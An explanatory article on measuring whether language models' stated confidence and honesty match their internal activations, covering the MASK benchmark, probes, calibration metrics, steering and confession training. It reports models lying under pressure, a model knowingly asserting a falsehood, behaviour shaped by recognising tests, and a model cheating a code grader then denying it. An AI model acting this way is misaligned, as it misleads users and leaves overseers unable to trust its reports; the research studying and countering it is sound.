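# Checking a language model's self-reports against its internal states

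## What a model says about itself and what can be measured inside it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can generate statements about how sure they are of an answer, why they gave it, or whether they followed an earlier instruction. These statements are self-reports. Developers can train a model to produce self-reports that sound candid and sensible, but a reader who sees only the text cannot tell whether they match anything inside the model. Researchers with access to the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while generating each word, and compare them with its self-reports.

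In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened. The model answers 1859, which is the year digging began, but the canal opened in 1869. The user then asks how sure it is, and the model answers 90%. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct, gives the answer a 35% chance of being correct.

The 90% is the model's stated confidence, which it generated as text in the same way as it generated "1859". The 35% is an internal reading, which a probe outside the model estimates from the activations, using patterns that went with right and wrong answers to other questions. A user who trusts the 90% copies the date, while one who sees the 35% looks it up. The difference could matter a great deal if the answer were a drug dose instead of a date. The gap may also indicate that the model computed something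 about its own unreliability that never reached the text, although the probe may be the one that is wrong.

### From text to activations

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment, drawing on the current token and the ones before it, and adds the adjustment to the vector:

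new vector = old vector + the layer's adjustment

A model's activations are the vectors it computes at every layer and token, and they are the measurable part of its internal state. They include the residual stream, which is the running total carried from the first layer to the last.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, though it can sometimes serve as a measure of the model's confidence in an answer. A model that is very likely to answer 1859 might split its probability between "1859" and "The canal opened in 1859", which makes each wording look less likely than the answer is.

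The "90" in "90% sure" is a token like any other, generated because it was a likely continuation. The architecture doesn't require it to depend on any information in the activations about whether the answer is correct.

A probe bypasses the text. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

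reading = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on answers they have already marked right or wrong. The probe can run alongside the model without changing its output.

Models get most of their basic ability from predicting the next token in huge amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune them, training them further towards a narrower goal. In fine-tuning by reward, the model writes answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring text more likely. A grader who knows that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 can penalise "1859, 90% sure" more heavily than "1859, 40% sure", which pushes the model towards stating sensible levels of confidence. But two models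 that write the same text get the same score, even if their activations differ.

### Accuracy and honesty

The wrong date may still be an honest answer, because honesty depends on whether the model says what it believes, while accuracy depends on whether the statement is true. For example, a model that believes the canal opened in 1859 is being honest when it gives that date, even though the date is wrong.

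To measure what a language model says separately from what it believes, researchers need to define "believes." *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, March 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief and is intended to make someone accept the statement as true. The benchmark uses scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, rather than checking the intent in each case.

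The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is about a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The tester asks the model about the proposition directly in a neutral conversation. *MASK*, the leaderboard page of Scale Labs, which co-developed the test, explains that the tester asks the main question three times. If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions that a model with a real belief should answer consistently. If the answers conflict, the tester records that the model has no belief about the proposition.

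In a separate conversation, the model gets a human-written pressure prompt in which a falsehood would serve some purpose, such as producing a flattering press statement. A second language model acts as judge and converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. The reply under pressure counts as a lie if its value differs from the model's belief. Comparing the belief with the true answer measures the model's accuracy.

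Most of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested lied often. Lie rates in their main table ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, and no model they show was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Cases that were neither lies nor honest answers were evasions or missing beliefs. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *The MASK Benchmark*, the team explains that other versions of the honesty metric weaken the correlation, and claims only that honesty does not improve with scale.

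The labels are decent but imperfect. The automated pipeline agreed with human labels on 86.4% of the 150 examples checked. After GPT-4o replied, the researchers also tried to take it out of its role and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

Some newer models have much higher honesty scores (the share of replies that are not lies), but scores still vary widely. On Scale Labs' private 500-example split, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 53%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the coding model it assesses and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a rerun with seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern of more computation without more honesty, but two were clearly more honest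 than that pattern predicts and also ranked at or near the top on accuracy. Frontier models can therefore achieve high honesty scores, but scale alone probably does not produce them.

Scores can also fall from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, records a drop in MASK honesty. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card, gives the figures as 85%, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. A lack of knowledge does not explain the drop, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed it. On a separate test of factual recall, Mythos 5.1 beat every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which it roughly tied. When the system prompt told it to, Mythos 5.1 would write, for example, that the moon landing was faked, while stating in its written reasoning that the claim was false and the request was low-harm.

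A model can raise its MASK score by evading the question or by having no stable belief, because both count as "not a lie". According to Scale Labs, these cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of replies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out another error that raises scores. A model sometimes tells the truth about the chosen proposition but lies about something else in the same reply, and MASK passes it. This flaw is serious for testing a lie detector on individual replies, but less so for comparing models, where the differences should still show.

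A high score also doesn't mean that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a social deduction game. GPT-5 scored high on honesty and was still about average as an impostor. The comparison is exploratory, with one data point per model.

MASK's deeper limitation as a check on self-reports is that it establishes what a model believes by asking it without pressure, so the "belief" is itself a self-report. If a model knowingly gave the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK would score it as honest. There is no sign that this is common, but models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that does so may not treat the neutral condition as neutral.

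cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internals. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the readouts linked an internal recognition of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little estimate of how that recognition changed behaviour, or in which direction. Those transcripts did not come from MASK, but they do show that a model's view of its situation can shape its conduct without necessarily appearing in its text.

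### Putting numbers on confidence

MASK sorts replies into lies, honest statements and evasions. Confidence comes in degrees, and scoring it takes other tools.

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. No single answer can show this, so the wrong date for the canal does not by itself prove the 90% miscalibrated; one in ten such answers ought to be wrong. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

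ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives ten answers with 0.9 confidence and gets six right, and gives ten with 0.5 confidence and gets five right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

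ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to ten answers and 0.1 to ten others, and gets half of each group right, putting each group in its own bin gives an ECE of 0.4. Putting all twenty answers in one bin gives an ECE of 0, because the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.5.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

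Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. On the canal answer alone, stating 90% confidence gives a penalty of 0.81, and stating 35% gives about 0.12. The score is also attractive as a training reward because, on average, a model cannot gain by overstating or understating its confidence. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q.

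Discrimination is a different virtue: how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Its standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(right scores higher than wrong) + ½ × P(tie)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means guessing. In the first example of twenty answers, 11 are right and 9 are wrong, which makes 99 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 30 pairs and ties in 49. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (30 + 24.5) ÷ 99, or about 0.55.

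A model's confidence scores can have perfect discrimination but poor calibration, or perfect calibration but no discrimination. Suppose a model gets ten of twenty questions right and gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. The scores rank every right answer above every wrong one, but they would badly mislead a user who reads "95% sure" on an answer that is always wrong. If the model instead gave 0.5 to all twenty answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a user decide which answers to check.

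| Twenty answers | ECE, bins of width 0.1 | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten (six right), 0.5 on ten (five right) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 on ten right, 0.95 on ten wrong | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 on all, ten right | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Scores that rank answers well but use a bad scale are easier to fix than scores that rank them badly. Changing 0.95 to 0.05 and leaving 0.99 alone nearly fixes the middle row, but no relabelling helps the bottom row, because its scores don't indicate which answers are right. The same metrics apply to stated confidence and to a probe's reading, so researchers can compare the two on the same set of answers.

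### Two routes to honest self-reports

In behavioural honesty training, developers reward a model for honest text or train it to imitate such text, without measuring its activations. This requires only a grader and, for training the model to report its confidence, questions with known answers.

The other route keeps that training and adds internal verification. Researchers compare the self-report with an internal reading, or change the activations and see whether the report changes too. Changing activations can alter a model's behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adding chosen vectors to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a technique called steering, raised its MASK honesty from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Working on a model's internals does not always improve honesty more than a plain instruction to be honest. When Ren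 and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B towards more honest internal representations, its honesty rose by 6.6 points, while the instruction raised it by 12.2. On the larger Llama-2-13B, the training raised honesty by 13.1 points and the instruction by 8.8. The case for this route therefore depends on whether checking activations catches or corrects false self-reports that training on text alone leaves in place.

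## The difference between knowing and saying

A confident wrong answer can have different causes inside a model. When a model wrongly gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, with a stated confidence of 90%, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes this answer from its correct ones, or they may contain a clear sign of error that didn't affect the stated confidence. These two faults need different fixes, even though they produce the same text.

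To tell them apart, researchers need three quantities for the same set of answers: how often the answers are right, what the activations encode about which ones are right, and what confidence the model states. If an internal reading stands in for what the activations encode, the ordinary calibration gap splits in two:

stated confidence − accuracy = (stated confidence − internal reading) + (internal reading − accuracy)

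The left bracket is an error of expression and the right bracket is an error of self-knowledge, and the two can cancel. Suppose a model gets 60% of a group of answers right, its internal reading averages 90%, and it states 60%. The internal reading is 30 points too high, but the model understates it by 30 points, so its stated confidence matches its accuracy on average. A grader who sees only the text would miss both errors.

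"Self-knowledge" here means only that the model's activations carry usable information about whether its answer is right, and it implies nothing about awareness.

### Four cases and their remedies

If a model's activations do not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its stated confidence cannot distinguish them either. Training it to express confidence better can at most teach it to state its average accuracy on every answer. The remedy is to give the model more information, for instance by training it on more facts or letting it look things up.

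In other cases, the activations contain information that the model doesn't express in words. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal scoring function ranks answers more accurately than any external one. In all three models tested, internal scoring found more knowledge than any external method, with an average relative gap of 40%.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities separate right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does, so the paper calls the problem a readout failure. It cites Miao and Ungar's finding that calibration and stated confidence lie along perpendicular directions in the activations.

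A language model may not learn on its own to put an internal signal into words. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a classical Chinese language model trained from scratch only to predict text. Its internal uncertainty signal grew stronger throughout training, yet the model did not express that uncertainty in words at any checkpoint. The remedy in such cases is to train the model to report the signal.

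A model may also have the signal and be able to express it, but contradict it on purpose because a falsehood serves the task, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did with the moon landing. More practice at expressing confidence would not have helped. Developers have to change what they reward or instruct the model to do, and a lie detector may catch some of the remaining falsehoods.

A report can also match an internal state by coincidence. A model might state 70% on every question about nineteenth-century history, and a probe might happen to read 70% on the canal question. The model would still state 70% if its internal state changed. Agreement over many questions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since both numbers could separately follow the difficulty of the question. Comsa and Shanahan, cited in *Don't Ask* (2026), define introspection as requiring a causal connection between the state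 and the report. Testing for that connection requires an experiment that changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it. If it does not, the model needs training that makes the report depend on the state.

### Disagreement need not be a lie

When a probe and a model's output disagree, it is tempting to conclude that the probe has found what the model "really" believes and that the output is a lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that were already old at the time. On three sets of factual questions, they compared the probability each model gave an answer with a linear probe's estimate that the answer was correct. They defined three classes of disagreement:

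- Confabulation: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers kept the quotation marks, because such a disagreement is necessary for a lie but not sufficient.
- Heterogeneity: the output and the probe do well on different subsets of the questions.

The probes were more accurate than the model's outputs in all six comparisons. For GPT-J, the margin ranged from 0.7 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 20.6 points on CREAK, a set of true and false assertions. Much of the advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probes made many errors there too. A weighted average of probe and output did better than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons, which suggests that the outputs contained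 information that the probe did not capture.

The team also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the questions and their answers. Its outputs then scored higher than the probe on the original model, by 6.9 points on SciQ's science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. So at least some of the original gap arose because the model hadn't been trained on the task. Both models are far weaker than current ones, and the rarity of "deception" in them is poor evidence about what a 2026 model does under pressure. The warning about interpretation still applies to current models, because any of the three explanations could explain why a probe disagrees with a model.

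### Matching oneself and matching the facts

Researchers call a report faithful if it matches the model's own estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. Suppose a model's internal estimate is 90% for answers that are right only 60% of the time. Stating 90% would be faithful but badly calibrated, while stating 60% would be calibrated but unfaithful. The 60% is more useful to a user deciding whether to trust an answer, but a developer trying to find out what the model has got wrong about itself would learn more from the 90%. The model's reports can be both faithful and calibrated only if its internal estimate is calibrated.

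Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness in ordinary prose, where models express doubt through words such as "possibly" more often than through percentages. The score, which they took from earlier work, treats a response as a list of N assertions:

F = 1 − (1/N) × sum over assertions of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Decisiveness is how firmly the wording states the assertion, scored from 0 to 1 by another language model. To measure intrinsic confidence, the researchers have the model answer the same question 20 more times and take the share of those answers that support the assertion, counting unclear cases as half.

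Suppose a model writes that the Suez Canal is in Egypt and probably opened in 1859. The judge gives the location a decisiveness of 1.0 and the date 0.7. All 20 extra answers support Egypt, while 8 support 1859 and 12 contradict it, so the intrinsic confidences are 1.0 and 0.4. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, and F is 1 minus their average, or 0.85. Without the "probably", the gap on the date would be 0.6 and F would fall to 0.70. F does not depend on the true opening date, so if all 20 answers had repeated 1859, the model could have stated that wrong date without hedging and scored 1.

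The "intrinsic confidence" in that last example measures how stable the model's text is from one sample to the next without using its activations, so the method works on closed models. But a model that repeats a misconception every time counts as fully confident, even if a probe on its activations would flag the answer.

Liu and colleagues score a whole dataset by averaging F across levels of confidence, so that a model cannot score well just by being firm on easy questions. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its F on a single-assertion answer equals its confidence, and its average over confidence levels from 0 to 1 is 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, their 16 models scored roughly that, averaging between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

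Faithfulness and factual calibration also differed in practice. In most models, the faithfulness score had only a weak to moderate correlation with calibration error. Two methods designed to improve factual calibration lowered the score from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's token probabilities, had mixed effects, raising the score in half of the cases.

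The researchers' remedy is a system prompt that tells the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedging language. This raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with using no uncertainty prompt, with little loss of accuracy. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with the researchers' prompt. It scored 0.68 or 0.69 with a prompt that didn't mention self-insight, so most of that gain came from encouraging hedges.

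Under the score's formula, a model that attached the same middling hedge (0.5) to every single-assertion answer would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75 without expressing any self-knowledge. The prompted models may not have hedged blindly, but a score of 0.75 can't rule it out, so the ranking of hedges needs a separate test.

In May, Liu and Cohan (2026) ran a similar test in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They objected to the earlier work on the grounds that models might use words like "perhaps" differently from people, but consistently. They therefore defined each hedge by how the model itself used it. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they averaged a model's intrinsic confidence (again from repeated samples) over the sentences containing each hedge.

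Models still did poorly when their hedges were judged by how they themselves used them. Different hedges had similar average confidences, even though confidence in individual answers usually spanned the whole range. The confidence a hedge stood for also changed between tasks. Predicting confidence from the hedge values learned on one dataset gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from that dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets.

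The order of hedges, from least to most confident, looked fairly stable across tasks, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more in most models. Much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B. They also tried a *MetaFaith*-style prompt on four models, and it made the hedges harder to tell apart in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread of confidence across hedges dropped from 0.29 to 0.13. This fits the suspicion that such prompts make models hedge more without making them much better at separating doubtful answers from solid ones.

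### Do models act on their confidence?

Repeated samples show how a model's text varies, but not whether the model has an internal state that works as confidence. One sign of such a state would be an effect on the model's behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues looked for this effect in decisions to abstain.

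Researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They asked for the models' stated confidence in a separate pass and also recorded a calibrated token probability, which is the probability a model gives its chosen option, rescaled using separate questions so that it agrees with accuracy. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its earlier token probability predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. When the researchers told the models to abstain below a given confidence, that earlier probability still mattered, and GPT-4o weighted it more heavily than the instruction called for.

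To test causation, the team steered Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations they could edit. They subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones. They then added the resulting vector, or its reverse, to the model's activations as it processed new questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

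A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a changed rule for turning confidence into a decision. The 67% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers defined the confidence shift as the gain in the best real option minus the gain in the abstain option, and a model that gives "abstain" less probability will almost by definition choose it less often. They also built the steering vector from the same contrast. The experiment shows that a direction in the activations controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence, meaning the model's estimate that it is right.

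Gemma 3's activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% of the variance in its token probability. Once the activations were taken into account, neither measure added much to predictions of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are lossy readouts of a richer internal representation. Yet a probe on the same activations ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, against 0.62 for the token probability. The activations held more information about Gemma 3's confidence than it expressed, but apparently little more about whether its answers were correct. This fits poorly with the large hidden-knowledge gap in *Inside-Out*, though a non-linear probe, or one on other activations, might have found more.

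Puzzlingly, stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it was worse at predicting correctness.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

In June, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, took up this puzzle with a design that separates answering from committing. In the first phase, a model answers a question and then, in a separate call, states how likely its answer is to be correct. It picks one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or in some runs a number from 0 to 100. The prompt doesn't mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its own answer again and chooses between giving that answer to a fictitious user and abstaining. Kumaran then computes, for each kind of confidence:

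decision–truth gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

A positive gap means that the signal predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. Four models answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Across the eight combinations of these models and two benchmarks, the median gap was +0.13 for the ten classes, +0.20 for the numbers (leaving out one combination in which nearly every number was 100) and +0.02 for calibrated token probability.

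The pattern also held in four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode) on up to four benchmarks each. The median gap was +0.16 for stated confidence and −0.03 for token probability, where token probability was available. The pattern did not depend on the warning in the abstention prompt that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on one benchmark from 72% to 35%, but the gaps remained.

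Kumaran takes seriously the rival explanation that stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of whether an answer is correct, and that the model abstains whenever this estimate falls below a threshold. This alone would produce a gap, so the raw gap cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 0.8 confidence, eight of them right, and ten with 0.4 confidence, four of them right, and commits whenever its confidence is above 0.5. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and reflects only how likely each answer is to be correct. Yet it predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, a gap of +0.29, which is larger than any of the medians in the study.

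Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the truth. He fitted a line predicting stated confidence from token probability, subtracted the prediction, and tested what the remainder could still predict. He argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy reading of the truth, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. He also did the reverse, subtracting from token probability the part that stated confidence predicted.

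| Models without reasoning, medians | Decision–truth gap | Remainder predicts abstention (AUROC) | Remainder predicts correctness (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten classes | +0.13 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Calibrated token probability | +0.02 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

After the subtraction, the remaining part of stated confidence still predicted abstention but was no longer related to correctness, while the remaining part of token probability predicted both. The size of the effect varied a lot. On the factual benchmark, Gemma 4's ten-class confidence kept 90% of its power to predict abstention, but GPT-4o's kept only 17%. The rival explanation therefore fits GPT-4o's ten-class reports fairly well, though GPT-4o's numerical reports kept 52%.

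The test excludes noise that enters only when the model reports its confidence, but it can't exclude error in a single estimate of correctness that the model uses both to state a confidence and to decide whether to commit. Such an error would push both in the same direction, so the remainder would predict abstention without predicting correctness, as Kumaran found. Statistically, this shared error is the same as a separate readiness to commit, since each is a component unrelated to truth that moves both the stated confidence and the decision. The analysis shows that this component exists, but not which description is better. Kumaran stresses that in several combinations the remainder predicted correctness worse than chance, which extra evidence about the truth should not do. However, the subtraction alone could cause this if the two signals share something other than truth.

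The activations help somewhat. Kumaran recorded them in Gemma 4 at the token right after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt, and trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would abstain. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the decision probe 0.94. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, they reached only 0.53 and 0.68, so most of the decision signal appeared later. That signal was also close to all-or-nothing, with readings that formed two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the cases, almost exactly the share on which the model later abstained.

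The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. This favours Kumaran's interpretation, because we would expect some overlap if the decision came from a noisy estimate of truth. But Gemma 4's abstentions on this benchmark were only weakly related to whether its answers were right. It abstained on 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, the smallest difference of the eight combinations. Noisy probes in a space with thousands of dimensions also tend to look perpendicular. Gemma 3 gave similar results despite a stronger link between abstention and error, so the results are less likely to be peculiar to one model.

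Steering provided the causal evidence. Kumaran built one vector from the difference between high and low stated confidence and another from the difference between high and low token probability, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Using what remained of the first vector to steer Gemma 4 towards low confidence during its decision made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained so rarely. What remained of the second vector also shifted abstention. In Gemma 3 the two original vectors were too similar to separate (cosine about 0.80), so the causal evidence comes only from Gemma 4.

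Kumaran accepts that stated confidence carries some information about whether an answer is correct. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, and in reasoning models it did this better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where both were available. But he claims that while the model's words describe the chance of being correct, the internal state behind them has more to do with whether the model will keep its answer. If so, a stated confidence of 90% can be caused by an internal state and match it closely, yet still mislead a user about how likely the answer is to be correct. Making the report more faithful to that state would not make it more accurate unless developers also made the state track correctness more closely.

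## What training on behaviour alone achieves

The most direct way to make a model's stated confidence track its correctness is to reward the model when the two match. But developers who train reasoning models with reinforcement learning usually score only the answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt adds nothing to the score.

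### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed that reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets c to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty for that one answer:

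R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer stated with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if stated with 90% confidence and −0.01 if stated with 10% confidence.

Let p be the answer's true chance of being right, given everything the model can work out. With probability p the model earns 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it loses q². On average it earns:

E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

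As with the Brier score alone, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, there is a 60% chance that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and a 35% chance that it opened in 1859. Answering 1869 with 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, and answering 1859 with 35% confidence gives 0.12. Answering 1859 with 90% confidence gives an average reward of −0.18.

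The reward needs both the correctness term and the calibration term. If developers rewarded only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Some other calibration penalties cause the same problem even with the correctness term. The logarithmic penalty, for example, is also smallest on average when the model states its true chance of being right, but it has no upper limit. A model that states 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for penalties with a bounded range, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough.

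They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To vary how much of the needed information the model had, they removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from each question. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone, then tried to get accurate confidence estimates using either a linear probe on its final layer or a second language model trained to predict whether its answers were right.

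| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, then probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, then second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
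| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all. RLCR improved both calibration and ranking with almost no loss of accuracy, and it beat the probe on every measure of confidence. This is evidence against reading confidence from activations, but the probe was simple and read a different model's activations. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a probe on the RLCR model's own activations would have done better than its stated confidence.

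The results on mathematics were less one-sided. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, which only matched the second model, and it was worse than that model at ranking answers (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78).

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model for this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

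An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. But *RL-ARC* (October 2026) still builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

### A separate reward for confessing

A model can misreport its conduct as well as its confidence, for instance by implying that it followed an instruction when it didn't. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for this case, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

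After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it did, and notes any ambiguities or judgement calls. A separate reward model grades the confession for completeness and accuracy. This grade affects only the reward for the confession, so a model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting it.

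The judge has no list of right verdicts to check against. If developers knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, they could simply penalise the violation. They therefore need a reason to think that a fallible judge will reward true confessions more often than false ones. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the "path of least resistance". The condition is:

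chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that the judge accepts a false denial

In their example, a model faces a hard programming problem. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favours the trick. The confession is a much easier task because the model can point to the line of code that cheats, and a judge can check one line more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If a denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time.

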